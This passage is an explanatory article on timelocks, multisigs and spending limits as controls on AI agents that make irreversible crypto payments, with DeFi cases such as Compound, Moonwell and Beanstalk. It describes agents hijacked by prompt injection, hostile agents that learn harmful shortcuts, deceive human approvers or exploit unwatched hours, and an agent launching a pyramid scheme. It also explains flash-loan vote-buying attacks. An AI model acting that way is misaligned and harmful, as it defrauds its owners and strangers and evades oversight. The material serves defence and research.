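# Timelocks, multisignature thresholds and spending limits as checks on AI agents that make irreversible payments

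## What are these checks, and why do irreversible payments need them?

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers keep identical copies of it, and no single body controls it. People use it to hold and send digital money, such as bitcoin, ether and stablecoins (tokens that their issuers try to keep worth one US dollar). Decentralised finance, or DeFi, means lending, trading and managing that money through programs on a blockchain instead of through banks. Nobody can normally take back a payment once the network has confirmed it, so DeFi projects guard large sums with checks that act before the money leaves. A timelock delays an approved payment for a fixed period, during which the public can see it. A multisignature wallet, or multisig, pays only when enough of its keyholders have signed. A spending limit caps how much can leave at once or in a day. AI agents, which are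 programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now hold wallets too, and their owners use the same checks.

### What makes a payment final

On Ethereum, where much of DeFi developed, payments become final when computers called validators vote on the record of transactions. Each validator has deposited ether (its stake), which it forfeits if it provably cheats. Edgington, who coordinates the work on making Ethereum's finality faster, explains how long this takes. The network makes room for a new block of transactions every 12 seconds, and a voting round lasts 32 of these slots. Finality takes two rounds in which validators with at least two thirds of the stake agree. The minimum is therefore 2 × 32 × 12 = 768 seconds, and the average payment takes about 960 seconds, or 16 minutes. After that, only one history can exist as long as less than a third of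 the stake is hostile. Attackers with more than a third could finalise two conflicting histories, but they would forfeit at least a third of all staked ether, almost 13 million coins.

The sender has no right to recall a payment during those 16 minutes. A recent payment can drop out if the network rearranges its newest blocks, but it usually goes back into a later one. The wait matters more to recipients. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, offers a faster transfer between blockchains that waits for only two blocks, about 20 seconds. It limits the total amount in transit on this route in case the network drops those blocks.

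Abraham, Buterin and Zanolini (2025) argue in *Finality Is in the Eye of the Behodler* that finality rests not only on votes but also on a social agreement about which chain and which rules count as the real ones. Communities have intervened before. In 2010 Bitcoin's developers discovered and corrected a bug within hours, while the affected blocks were still recent. In 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO, most of the Ethereum community adopted new software that undid the theft. This is mostly consistent with Edgington's statement that nobody has ever rewritten Ethereum's history, because the 2016 change left the old blocks in place and moved the money by a special rule. Both interventions were responses to threats against a whole network. The owner of one drained wallet can't count on similar help, which becomes even less likely as the chain grows.

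Card and bank payments go through institutions that can reopen them. A US credit-card holder has 60 days from the first statement showing an error to dispute it, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), and the issuer must finish its error-resolution procedure within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, according to the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB (2020). For ordinary US bank transfers, *Reversals and Enforcement*, from the network's rule-maker, Nacha, gives the sender five banking days after settlement to reverse a payment that was a duplicate or had the wrong amount, the wrong recipient or certain wrong dates. However, the receiving bank has no obligation to process the reversal and may send it back if the account is empty, as Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024) warns. The sending bank may also ask for the money back for any reason, but Nacha's *Risk Management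 Topics* (2024) lets the receiving bank refuse, so long as it reports its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days.

Britain goes further and makes payment firms compensate people whom scammers trick into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counts £316 million returned between October 2024 and March 2026, 88% of the losses in eligible claims. The scheme covers individuals, as well as businesses and charities with an annual income under £1 million, and pays up to £85,000 a claim. A company that loses a large sum from its treasury therefore gets little or nothing.

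Some bank payments are irrevocable too. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* describes the US instant-payment service Zelle this way, and notes that consumers who authorise a payment to a scammer cannot get a refund. But a bank knows its customer and can question or hold a payment before sending it. On a blockchain, nobody does this unless the owner has arranged it in advance.

### Keys, contracts and the people who can change them

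Control of a blockchain account depends on a private key, a secret number that produces the signatures the network accepts. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares this key with the credentials that programs use for ordinary web services. A web service can issue a credential that works for only a few tasks and revoke it later, whereas a private key is a bearer asset, like cash, so anyone who has it can spend the account's money.

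A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold assets and release them by its own rules, without a keyholder signing each payment. Most of the checks discussed here are smart contracts. Builders usually cannot edit a contract after they deploy it, so those who want to be able to repair their code use a fixed contract that passes every call to a second, replaceable one. Replacing the second contract, or the settings that govern it, is called an upgrade. An upgrade needs at least as much protection as a payment, because the new code could release everything the old code held.

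In a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, token holders vote on such changes and on spending. The lending protocol Compound documents a typical process, in which anyone with more than 25,000 COMP tokens can propose a change. Voting lasts three days, and a proposal passes with a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour. An approved proposal then waits two days in a timelock before it can take effect. A bridge locks assets on one blockchain and releases matching assets on another. Whoever can authorise its releases controls the whole locked pool, which is why large thefts have so often targeted bridges.

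### One payment through each check

Suppose a DAO keeps $5 million in stablecoins and has an AI agent that pays its contractors. The agent is about to send $200,000 to a firm that audits code. If it simply holds the private key, it needs no one's approval. It signs the transaction, and a few seconds later the money is in someone else's account.

**With a timelock**, the timelock contract holds the $5 million because it will make the payment. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the manual for a widely used ready-made version, describes separate roles for proposer, executor and canceller. Say the DAO sets a minimum delay of 48 hours and makes the agent a proposer.

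1. Queue. The agent schedules the payment. The contract computes a fingerprint of the exact request, including recipient and amount, and starts the timer.
2. Wait. For 48 hours anybody can look at the request, and nobody can carry it out. The fingerprint means that nobody can swap in a different recipient either.
3. Execute. Once the timer runs out, an executor triggers the payment. If the DAO has named no executors, anyone may do it.
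4. Cancel. At any point before execution, a canceller can wipe the request. The agent may schedule it again, but the clock starts from zero.

The fingerprint also makes a second, identical request fail unless the proposer deliberately changes one number in it, so an agent that retries after a network error does not pay the auditor twice.

The delay would be useless if a thief could set it to zero first. In OpenZeppelin's design, a change to the minimum delay must go through the same queue, so it also waits 48 hours. The exception is an outside administrator, whom a team may appoint to help with the initial set-up. OpenZeppelin advises removing the administrator afterwards.

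By default, the contract also makes each initial proposer a canceller, who can cancel any pending request. An agent with both powers could cancel the DAO's own attempt to remove it, so the DAO should take away the agent's power to cancel and give it to someone else. In *The Right Way To Multisig*, the security firm Recon makes a similar point about human signers. It argues that a timelock alone does little except delay a bad payment, and that it is most useful when someone outside the group of signers can cancel. *ERC-8306*, a proposed Ethereum standard for delaying privileged actions, starts from the opposite situation, in which there is no delay and a thief with a stolen administrator key acts before defenders have time to respond.

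**With a multisig**, the agent drafts the payment and the wallet sends it only after at least m of its n keyholders have signed. In a 3-of-5 wallet, any three keyholders can send the $200,000, or the whole $5 million. A thief needs m keys, and the owners can lose up to n − m keys without locking themselves out. Recon recommends a threshold of about 70% for risky actions and gives 5-of-7 as an example. In theory, that is safer than 3-of-5 because a thief needs five keys instead of three, while the owners can still lose two.

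Requiring several keys to approve a payment greatly reduces the risk of theft if keys are stolen independently. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a given year, a thief has about a 0.12% chance of getting at least three of five keys, and about a 0.0006% chance of getting at least five of seven. But real signers use the same software, work for the same firm and read the same messages, so a shared failure, in which one fault defeats several signers together, can make those figures meaningless.

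One participant usually prepares the transaction and the others approve it, which, as Recon points out, puts a lot of trust in whoever prepared it. If the agent prepares it and the signers see only a string of code, they are blind signing, which means approving a transaction without being able to see what it will do. If the agent also holds one of the five keys, any payment it signs needs only two people's signatures to go through.

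A **threshold signature** enforces a similar quorum with one key split into shares, so that any m holders can together produce one ordinary signature. A multisig instead has n separate keys and a contract that counts signatures, so in the usual set-up anyone can look up the signers and the rule. The standard way to split a key uses a polynomial of degree m − 1 whose value at zero is the key, and each holder gets one point on the curve. For m = 2 the curve is a straight line. Two points determine the line, but one point reveals nothing about the key, because a line can be drawn through that point and any possible key. In a properly built scheme, the holders compute the signature from their shares without ever putting the key together.

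On the network, the result looks like a payment from an account with a single key. This works even on blockchains that have no multisig contracts, and it keeps the signers' identities private. But outsiders cannot check that the quorum exists, so they have to trust whoever runs it.

**With a spending limit**, whether a payment goes through depends on its size. Suppose the DAO caps the agent at $50,000 per payment and $100,000 per day. The $200,000 request fails. The agent could split it into four payments of $50,000 to stay within the per-payment cap, but the daily cap would stop the third. A per-payment cap alone limits very little, because the agent can make a hundred small payments in a row. The cap also has to be set where the agent can't change it, either in a contract or with a separate service that must sign each payment. Telling the agent in its instructions to spend no more than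 $50,000 doesn't enforce the cap, so it fails when the agent doesn't follow its instructions, which is when the owner needs the cap.

An **allowlist** restricts where money can go. The contract rejects a payment to the auditor, whatever the amount, unless the auditor's address is on the list, and even then the payment must satisfy the other rules. Recon describes a narrow version for routine work, in which a signer can immediately move funds between two contracts that the team chose during set-up, and can do nothing else. A thief with that signer's key can move money between those two contracts but cannot take it away, provided the thief cannot edit the list.

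Different actions can have different checks. Recon suggests sorting actions by risk, with few signatures and a short wait for small operating costs, and a high threshold and a long wait for upgrades, fund transfers and changes of ownership. The DAO in the example might let the agent pay listed contractors up to the cap immediately, but require anything else, including the $200,000, to go through a 5-of-7 multisig and then a 48-hour timelock. The DAO accepts that it may lose some payments under the cap so that they stay fast.

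### Does an AI agent change the problem?

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that giving agents cryptocurrency would produce kinds of harm that giving them ordinary money would not. Their argument rests on four properties of blockchains: no authority can halt transactions, nobody can reverse them, accounts carry no real names, and strangers can trade through a contract without trusting each other. They expect the new harms to arise when these properties are combined with agents that make mistakes, may have the wrong goals and can operate in large numbers.

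Marino and Juels's running example is an agent told to grow its owner's holdings as it sees fit. It launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Nobody can delete the contract, so it may go on collecting from victims after the agent is gone, which they call "autonomy". Investigators may be unable to tell which agent wrote the scheme, or that an agent wrote it at all ("anonymity"). The agent could also use the proceeds to post a reward that a contract pays out automatically, and so recruit helpers who would never have trusted it or who don't know they work for a machine ("automaticity"). Marino and Juels would treat even access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability, one of the abilities developers test for before releasing a model, because money is useful for almost any goal.

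Marino and Juels also record objections, some of them good. Exchanges, where people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, often identify their customers and can block them. Stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, and Ethereum has undone a theft at least once. Marino and Juels accept that these safeguards make the harms milder, but add that an agent could use lax exchanges, or mixing services that obscure where money came from. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the field, that Circle and Tether, the issuers of the main dollar stablecoins, do freeze tokens in response to sanctions requests. A freeze has a real chance of helping the DAO that has just lost $200,000 if the issuer agrees to act before the thief swaps the stablecoins for something without an issuer, but the DAO can't rely on that.

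Another objection is that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new culprit. Marino and Juels answer that the harm is new because agents combine scale, a tendency to err and a habit of pursuing intermediate goals, among other properties. I think this is the weaker half of their case, or at least the less relevant half here. Thieves were permanently draining wallets long before agents had them, and instant bank transfers can be just as hard to recall. An agent makes the danger come up more often, because its owner has given signing power to a program that may read strangers' messages all day and act on them. The remedies Marino and Juels suggest researching include spending limits and multisigs that need human signatures, which DeFi already uses to guard against people.

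A wallet automates payments, letting an agent pay without a person approving each step. Banks can offer programs the same thing without a blockchain. Some enthusiasts and some critics say a wallet also makes an agent autonomous, because it can earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues reject this, and they distinguish two kinds of autonomy. (Juels edited their survey with Giulia Fanti, so it is partly a correction from within the same camp.) An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed script, and a wallet doesn't make it more intelligent. It has execution autonomy if others cannot tamper with it or shut it down, and a wallet doesn't provide that either, since the operator can still switch off the servers.

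They are right about the usual arrangement, in which an agent runs on machines that its owner controls. But switching off the agent does not bring back money it has already sent, or stop a contract it has already deployed. Marino and Juels also point to projects that run agents on decentralised networks of protected hardware, where it may be far less clear who could shut an agent down. The survey, too, lists unstoppable agents among the dangers that researchers should assess.

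### Mistaken, hijacked or hostile

An agent with a wallet can go wrong in three ways, and the checks do not work equally well against them.

A **mistaken** agent tries to do what its owner wants but makes an error. It might read a $20,000 invoice as $200,000, or pay the right sum to an old address. It doesn't try to get around limits and has no reason to hide what it did, so any check that makes someone look at the payment has a fair chance of catching the error.

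A **hijacked** agent works for an outsider. The attacker can often hijack it without the private key, by planting instructions in a web page, message or document that the agent reads. This technique is called prompt injection. The agent then signs a valid payment to the attacker, and the network cannot distinguish it from a legitimate one. The attacker will try to stay under the limits, but may not know what they are.

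A **hostile** agent pursues aims that its owner would reject, without any outsider's help. According to Marino and Juels, this can happen when developers reward the wrong thing and the agent learns a harmful shortcut, or when training leaves it with goals that nobody intended. Money would help it pursue nearly any such goal. The agent may know the spending caps, the signers and the hours when nobody watches the payment queue. It can also try to manipulate the people who approve payments, and Marino and Juels call for research into how agents might deceive them into rubber-stamping one.

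Marino and Juels classify hijacking an agent as misuse, along with an owner setting an agent to commit crimes. Criminal owners are a separate problem, because a timelock or a cap restricts an agent only if the person who sets it wants the agent restricted.

On the blockchain, all three can look like the same $200,000 payment to an address the DAO has never paid before. The people who can cancel the payment usually have to decide before they know which of the three it is.

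Speed is a separate property that makes each of the three worse. Algithami notes that a compromised agent could drain a wallet before any human could intervene. An uncompromised agent with a bug in a loop could do the same. A daily cap of $100,000 limits the total paid out each day, whether the agent makes two requests or two thousand. A 48-hour timelock delays every request, but two thousand of them can come due together, and someone has to find the bad one before then. A multisig blocks each payment until people sign, but people who face two thousand requests a day will either stop signing or sign without reading.

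## What does a delay buy, and what does it cost?

A delay protects money only if people can use it. Someone has to notice the queued action, decide that it is wrong and act before the timer runs out:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < delay

For a delay to help, someone must also be able to cancel the action, or the people with money at stake must be able to withdraw their money before the action takes effect. If neither is possible, a longer delay gives no more protection than a short one.

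Suppose the DAO with $5 million and a 48-hour timelock has a hijacked agent, which queues $200,000 at 6 pm on a Friday for a thief posing as the auditor. The money can leave at 6 pm on Sunday. If the treasurer checks the queue only at 9 am on working days, she first sees the payment on Monday, 15 hours after it could leave. With an automatic alert, she would know within an hour. If she then took five hours to reach the real auditor, who has sent no invoice, and three of the DAO's five cancellers took another 12 hours to sign, they would cancel the payment within 18 hours, at least 30 hours before it could leave. But if the DAO could cancel only by a vote on Compound's timetable, which takes a week, the money could leave before the vote ended, even with the alert.

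People who protect themselves by leaving also need time to get out. L2BEAT, a group that rates the security of networks built on top of Ethereum, defines the "exit window" in *The Risk Rosette Framework* as the upgrade delay minus the time it takes to withdraw. If a network announces an upgrade ten days ahead and a withdrawal takes three days, its users have seven days to notice and decide.

### Cancelling, reversing and leaving

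OpenZeppelin's TimelockController relies on someone, ideally an outsider, to cancel pending actions. A thief who steals the canceller's key can block everything the team tries to do but can't use the key to take money. In *The Right Way To Multisig*, Recon also prefers to restrict who may execute an action once the delay ends. When several actions are waiting and anybody can trigger them, a stranger could run them in an order the team never intended.

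Compound's timelock follows a token vote. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* reports that Compound Labs, which wrote the protocol, set it up this way to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to give up its own role as the main decision-maker. Two days of review, a three-day vote and the two-day timelock mean that every change takes seven days, including urgent repairs.

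In *Bitcoin Covenants*, Möser, Eyal and Sirer (2016) proposed a version for individual owners, called a vault. An ordinary key starts a withdrawal, which completes only after a set period. Until then, the owner can reverse it with a separate recovery key kept somewhere safe. Even a thief who has stolen both keys cannot easily take the coins, because the owner can keep reversing each attempt, and this makes the keys much less attractive to steal. The vault required an addition to Bitcoin's scripting language, which could not restrict where coins might go next. The owner must also watch the blockchain, because the recovery key can reverse a withdrawal only during the waiting period.

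Lido faced a harder version of the exit problem. It pools people's ether, stakes it for them and gives them a token called stETH in return. Holders of a different token, LDO, vote on how Lido works, so the people who make the rules may not be the people whose ether is at risk. A fixed delay would not help stETH holders much. Lido's *Dual Governance* explains that everyone who stops staking on Ethereum must go through a single queue with limited capacity, and a mass departure could take weeks or months. A delay long enough for everyone to leave would make ordinary changes far too slow.

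Lido therefore lets opposition lengthen the wait. Lido's *Guide to Dual Governance* describes how this works:

1. An approved change normally waits three days.
2. Holders who object deposit their stETH in an escrow contract. Once it holds 1% of all stETH, the wait grows to between 5 and 45 days, depending on how much they deposit.
3. If the escrow reaches 10%, a "rage quit" begins. No change can take effect until everyone in the escrow has left Lido.
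4. Those who leave get ether that the LDO voters can't touch, but they must wait another 60 to 180 days before they can withdraw it.

A group with more than 1% but less than 10% can delay changes but not block them. A "cooldown" follows the veto period, and pending changes can go ahead during it even if the opposition is still above 1%. Runtime Verification, a firm that reviewed the design, proved that when no rage quit occurs, the wait is at most the lock period for the highest level of opposition, plus two fixed periods and a couple of seconds. It also proved a result about how long stakers have to react.

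In the discussion under *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, Lido's original proposal for this mechanism, a participant asked whether someone could use it to obstruct useful changes. The participant also worried that more than half of all stakers might leave during a long dispute. A Lido contributor replied that even delaying a change means locking up 1% of everything deposited. That is $330 million on deposits of $33 billion, Runtime Verification's figure at the time of its review. The contributor also thought that if so many people wanted to leave, something must already have gone terribly wrong.

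Lido's Dual Governance took effect in 2025 after a vote of about 53.6 million LDO to 20,000. It came with a seven-member committee. Four members can put the system into an emergency mode, and five can then disable it. That power was due to expire in June 2026, and earlier that year Lido proposed extending it for another year.

L2BEAT grades rollups, networks that process transactions away from Ethereum and post the results there, partly on how long they delay upgrades. Under *The Stages Framework*, a Stage 1 rollup must give users at least seven days to exit before an upgrade takes effect, unless the upgrade comes from the rollup's security council. The council must have at least eight members, and 75% of them must agree. Stage 2 requires a 30-day exit window, even for upgrades that a DAO has approved, and lets the council step in only over errors that the chain can prove, such as two valid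 proofs that contradict each other.

IPTF, the Ethereum Foundation's task force on institutional privacy, cites a 2025 study in which 86% of 129 projects allowed instant upgrades with no exit window. IPTF points out that an operator who can upgrade instantly can also remove the emergency exit.

Many rollups have a second delay, on withdrawals. It gives watchers time to challenge a false claim about who owns what, and has traditionally lasted seven days. In notes from a discussion about cutting it to about one day, the L2 Interop Working Group recorded that the seven days were meant to give people time to organise if someone was blocking the challengers' transactions, and were never based on the number of steps in a challenge. Computers can do their part much faster, so nearly all of the wait is for people to notice and agree on what to do. Every customer who withdraws by this route has to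 wait too.

### Compound's Proposal 62

Compound pays lenders and borrowers a bonus in its own token, COMP. In 2021 it split the bonus equally between the two sides of each market, which had odd effects, such as effectively paying people to borrow in some markets. Proposal 62 was meant to let voters set a separate rate for each side and to fix an earlier bug. Tom's Hardware's *Compound Labs Accidentally Gave Away $162 Million of Its COMP Token* dates the proposal to 21 September. Several community members vetted it, and Rekt's *Overcompensated* describes it as professionally checked. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on 29 September, after eight days in public view.

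The new code contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. The claims began at around 22:20 UTC. About three and a half hours later, when The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) came out, users had taken about 168,000 COMP, worth some $50 million. Customers' deposits were safe, but Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any change would take seven days. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, the amount in the contract that paid the rewards.

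That limit didn't hold, because more COMP flowed into the contract from a larger reserve while the repair waited. Tally, which runs voting software for DAOs, reported in its newsletter that this raised the total at risk to about 480,000 COMP.

Within hours of the discovery, a community member called Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have turned off COMP rewards until someone could write a proper fix. But other services claimed COMP automatically as part of their customers' transactions, which would have failed if claims were turned off. Some voters thought that was worse than losing the remaining tokens. The proposal passed by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, and Tally's newsletter, written 18 hours before the proposal was due to take effect, treated it as the coming repair. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) records that Arr00 cancelled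 it on 6 October, after the vote, because of the damage it would have done to those services.

Proposal 64 fixed the bug without making claims fail. It passed unopposed and took effect on 8 October according to Compound Digest, or 9 October according to Blockworks. The bug was therefore live for nine or ten days, and Compound still needed Proposal 65 to restore normal claims in every market.

Published loss figures range from $60 million to $162 million, mostly because they count different tokens. In the most useful tally, from Compound Digest, users wrongly claimed about 363,000 COMP, returned 163,000 and left about 200,000 lost. Another 130,000 stayed in the contract unclaimed, so about 493,000 were exposed in total. Each COMP was worth roughly $300.

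| Figure | Source | Tokens that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| $80 million | The Block | 280,000, the supposed worst case on the first night |
| Up to $140 million | Tally | 480,000 at risk after more flowed in |
| $162 million | Tom's Hardware | All 493,000 exposed tokens, at about $330 each |
| Over $100 million | Blockworks | The 363,000 that users claimed |
| $60 million | Tally | The 190,000 or so that users had not returned |

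Only the last of these is a loss in the ordinary sense, and COMP holders bore it, because the extra tokens diluted theirs.

The delay could account for only part of this loss. Users took 168,000 COMP in the first few hours, before anyone could have written and tested a repair, and about 195,000 more over the following days. A perfect repair that first night would therefore have saved at most 195,000 COMP, or about $58 million, before counting what users later returned. Even a one-day process would have been too slow to stop nearly half of the claims.

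The delay before the upgrade achieved nothing, since nobody found the bug during those eight days. The delay before Proposal 63, the emergency fix, gave people time to work out that it would break other services, and Arr00 could still withdraw it. Cancelling it added only a day or two to the wait, because Proposal 64 was already on its way.

### Nomad and Moonwell

The mistake that ruined the Nomad bridge was public for almost six weeks before anyone used it. According to Halborn's *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, an upgrade on 21 June 2022 stopped one of the bridge's contracts from properly checking the messages that released money. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* describes the upgrade as routine. On 1 August somebody used the flaw, others copied them, and together they took about $190 million.

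The faulty Nomad code was live for 41 days before it was exploited, longer than the exit window L2BEAT requires at its highest stage. Those 41 days were not a timelock, because the code was already running, but they show how long a serious error can remain public before an attacker notices it. In *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, Tong argues that anyone could have narrowed down the danger fairly easily, because no auditor had reviewed the faulty code. Tong's firm, Zellic, makes a tool that tracks unaudited code, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, comparing the audited code with the code about to be deployed, as Zellic advises, would have singled out the part that needed review.

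Moonwell's error in February 2026 was simpler. Moonwell is a lending protocol that accepts cbETH as collateral. cbETH is a token for ether staked through the exchange Coinbase, and each one was worth about 1.12 ether, or $2,200. To get the dollar price, the software has to multiply 1.12 by the price of ether. Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that an upgrade to the price feeds on 15 February left out the multiplication, so Moonwell valued each cbETH at $1.12.

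When a borrower's collateral no longer covers the loan, lending protocols let anyone repay the debt and take the collateral. Bots do this automatically, and they started in the same block as the upgrade. For about a dollar of repaid debt, they could seize a token worth $2,200. Other users put up very little collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price. Anthias Labs, Moonwell's risk manager, cut the borrowing cap to almost nothing within four minutes. That stopped new borrowing, but the bots could still seize collateral on existing loans, and correcting the price required a vote.

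Accounts differ on how long the correction had to wait. cryptonewz (2026) describes a governance vote plus a five-day timelock, whereas Rekt gives five days for the vote and timelock together. Rekt's version fits Moonwell's own older description of the process: three days of voting, a 24-hour timelock on the network where people vote, and another 24 hours on the network where the change takes effect.

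Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in loans that nobody was likely to repay. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, puts the net losses of 181 borrowers at $2.68 million. The two figures overlap and shouldn't be added together, because a borrower who lost the collateral could still keep the borrowed money. The borrowers' losses also give some indication of what the wait cost. At the plan's price of $2,200 per cbETH, they imply that bots seized at least 1,218 cbETH, about 120 more than the 1,096 that Anthias Labs reported. If both counts are right, roughly a tenth of the seizures, worth about $270,000, came after Anthias Labs' count, and the rest happened too quickly for any repair to prevent them.

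The record shows that AI helped with the code change and that nobody caught the mistake, but it doesn't establish that AI made the mistake. The change lists Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, as a co-author, and Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to that change. Rekt says the AI made the error, but the contributions it lists for Claude are validation code and tidying up, not the missing multiplication. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, reviewed all four files and left four comments, human reviewers approved the change, and 99.1% of the votes were in favour. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed Claude later conceded that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, but still criticised the testing.

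A very simple test would have caught the error. Mikko Ohtamaa, a developer whom Rekt quotes, pointed out that Moonwell had tests but none that checked whether the price was sensible. While the upgrade was in the queue, anyone could have run it on a copy of the blockchain and seen a $2,200 asset priced at $1.12.

### When nobody reads the queue

At Compound and Moonwell, voters had days to review a faulty change and approved it almost unanimously. Such a vote can mean that many people checked the code, or that each assumed somebody else had. A longer delay does not help if nobody who reads the queue can recognise the problem.

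A timelock on upgrades can do more harm than good, because the repair for a faulty upgrade has to wait in the same queue. Suppose, for illustration, that a faulty upgrade costs $10 million at once, plus $1 million for each day the repair waits. A two-day timelock saves $10 million if someone catches the fault before the upgrade takes effect, and costs an extra $2 million if nobody does. If reviewers catch a share q of the faults, the timelock breaks even when 10q = 2(1 − q), or q = 1/6, so it saves money on average if they catch more than about 17% of faulty upgrades. The calculation leaves out deliberate attacks, which strengthen the case for a delay, and the harm from holding up good changes, which weakens it.

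Agents can make a queue harder to review by filling it with many payments. At one minute each, reading 2,000 payments would take one person more than 33 hours of a 48-hour delay, not counting time to investigate any of them. This is another reason to let small payments to listed recipients skip the queue.

Software can do some of the reviewing. In response to Proposal 62, Compound's community discussed testing and simulating future proposals more rigorously. Recon sells a service that runs a pending change on a copy of the blockchain and checks whether it breaks rules that should always hold, so that a canceller can stop it in time. The tests have to be the right ones, as Moonwell found out, but a computer will at least run them on every item.

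### Essential notice, or a pause before the same outcome?

Supporters of timelocks say users need notice before someone changes the rules that govern their money. Recon argues that a delay lets outside experts check an upgrade and gives users a chance to leave if they dislike it or if a thief has taken over the multisig. L2BEAT's and Lido's rules rest on the same reasoning. Most of the evidence is about what happens without a delay. An owner who can replace a contract instantly can take everything in it before anybody reacts, and the lack of a timelock contributed to the theft from the trading platform Drift.

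Critics say that a timelock often only postpones the result. Tally raised this after Proposal 62, when the process badly hampered the response while users kept draining tokens. It suggested that shorter delays might make sense while a few large holders dominated many protocols' votes, since that concentration should in theory make a hostile takeover less likely. It also suggested a fast track with a higher voting threshold, and pointed to Aave, a rival lender with a partly centralised way to make emergency changes. Critics cite Compound, Moonwell and malicious proposals that passed while the warning period ran. In each of these failures, there was notice of the change, but nobody stopped it in time.

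The published record probably makes timelocks look worse than they are, because people write about the thefts and losses that follow when a delay fails, but there may be nothing to report when a canceller removes a bad item from the queue. Proposal 63 is a rare documented success, and it was documented because it happened in the middle of a well-known failure. We can't tell from these cases how often delays succeed. They do support the narrower conclusion that a delay is worth having if someone competent reads the queue and can act on it, and that the critics are right if there is no such person.

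Another suggestion is to treat repairs differently from other changes. The contributor who answered questions about Lido's design said it should not rely on the main governance process for anything urgent. For instance, a guardian can have the power to pause a contract immediately, while new code is still subject to the delay. The guardian could misuse this power, but a wrongful pause is usually easier to undo than a wrongful payment.

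The case for a separate route is becoming stronger because attackers can read the queue too. Anyone who reads a queued repair can learn where the flaw is and roughly how long it will stay open. When Lido proposed keeping its emergency committee for another year, one reason it gave was that AI-powered security tools were finding more and more flaws in DeFi code already in use, including unexploited weaknesses in Lido's own code. Those tools help defenders notice a bad upgrade sooner, but they also help a thief who is studying a repair that can't take effect for another week to work faster.

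## Why do governance takeovers succeed despite votes and waiting periods?

A DAO's timelock carries out any proposal that has won its vote once the waiting period ends. The contract can't check whether the voters understood the proposal or bought their votes an hour earlier, so a thief who can win a vote doesn't need to steal a key or break the timelock.

### How votes acquire a price

A proposal is usually a list of instructions, such as sending funds to an address or giving someone new permission to replace a piece of code. If the proposal is approved, the contracts run the instructions exactly as written. Each token normally carries one vote, and holders can delegate their votes to someone else.

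Dotan, Yaish and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* that people who have never used a platform can buy a say in how it is run, because its governance tokens trade on open markets. These outsiders can also borrow tokens or pay holders to vote a certain way.

Suppose a proposal needs a quorum of Q votes in favour, and other people cast N votes against it. An attacker who votes alone needs v tokens, where

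v ≥ Q and v > N

If an attacker needs v tokens to win a vote, buying them at price p and later selling them at p′ costs v × (p − p′) plus fees. Borrowing them costs only interest. The attack is profitable if winning the vote gives access to more money than the attack costs. The total value of the DAO's tokens doesn't appear in the formula, because the attacker doesn't have to outvote holders who don't vote.

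Suppose a DAO has $5 million in its treasury and has issued 100 million tokens worth 10 cents each. If holders of 4% of the tokens vote against a malicious proposal, and the quorum is no higher than 4%, an attacker can pass it with just over 4 million tokens, which cost about $400,000. If the attacker can resell them for half of that, control of the $5 million costs a net $200,000. The real cost would be higher, because a large purchase would push up the token's price and an alarming proposal might bring out more opponents, but how much higher depends mostly on whether anyone notices in time.

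Borrowing voting tokens can be far cheaper than buying them. In a flash loan, the borrower takes and repays the money within a single transaction, and the network undoes the whole transaction if the repayment fails. The lender's risk of default is so low that it can lend a stranger hundreds of millions of dollars without collateral. The usual defence is a snapshot, which counts the tokens each person held at an earlier block. Basis Desk's *DeFi Governance Attacks Explained* (2026), an AI-written explainer, notes that snapshots force attackers to buy their tokens or borrow them for longer.

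### Beanstalk: the wait came before the votes

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, had an emergency procedure that let a two-thirds majority put a proposal into effect immediately once it had been public for a day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted two proposals, one of which included a donation to Ukraine, and waited out the day. In a single transaction, the attacker then took flash loans of about $1 billion, used them to gain more than two thirds of the votes, approved the transfer of Beanstalk's funds and repaid the loans.

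Beanstalk lost about $182 million. The attacker kept less than $80 million, partly because much of the rest was in Beanstalk's own token, whose price collapsed.

During the one-day wait, the proposal did not have the votes to pass. The attacker got them by borrowing tokens for a few seconds, and no delay followed the vote. A snapshot of token holdings taken when the attacker submitted the proposal would have given the borrowed tokens no votes. A delay after the vote would at least have let depositors see that the proposal had passed while their money was still there.

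### Neutron: $20,199 for control of $9.3 million

Neutron is one of the Cosmos blockchains, a family of networks that share software and pass tokens to one another. It went into maintenance mode in June 2026, according to Molly White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. Its token, NTRN, was worth very little by then, but two applications on the network, Astroport and Drop, still held millions of dollars.

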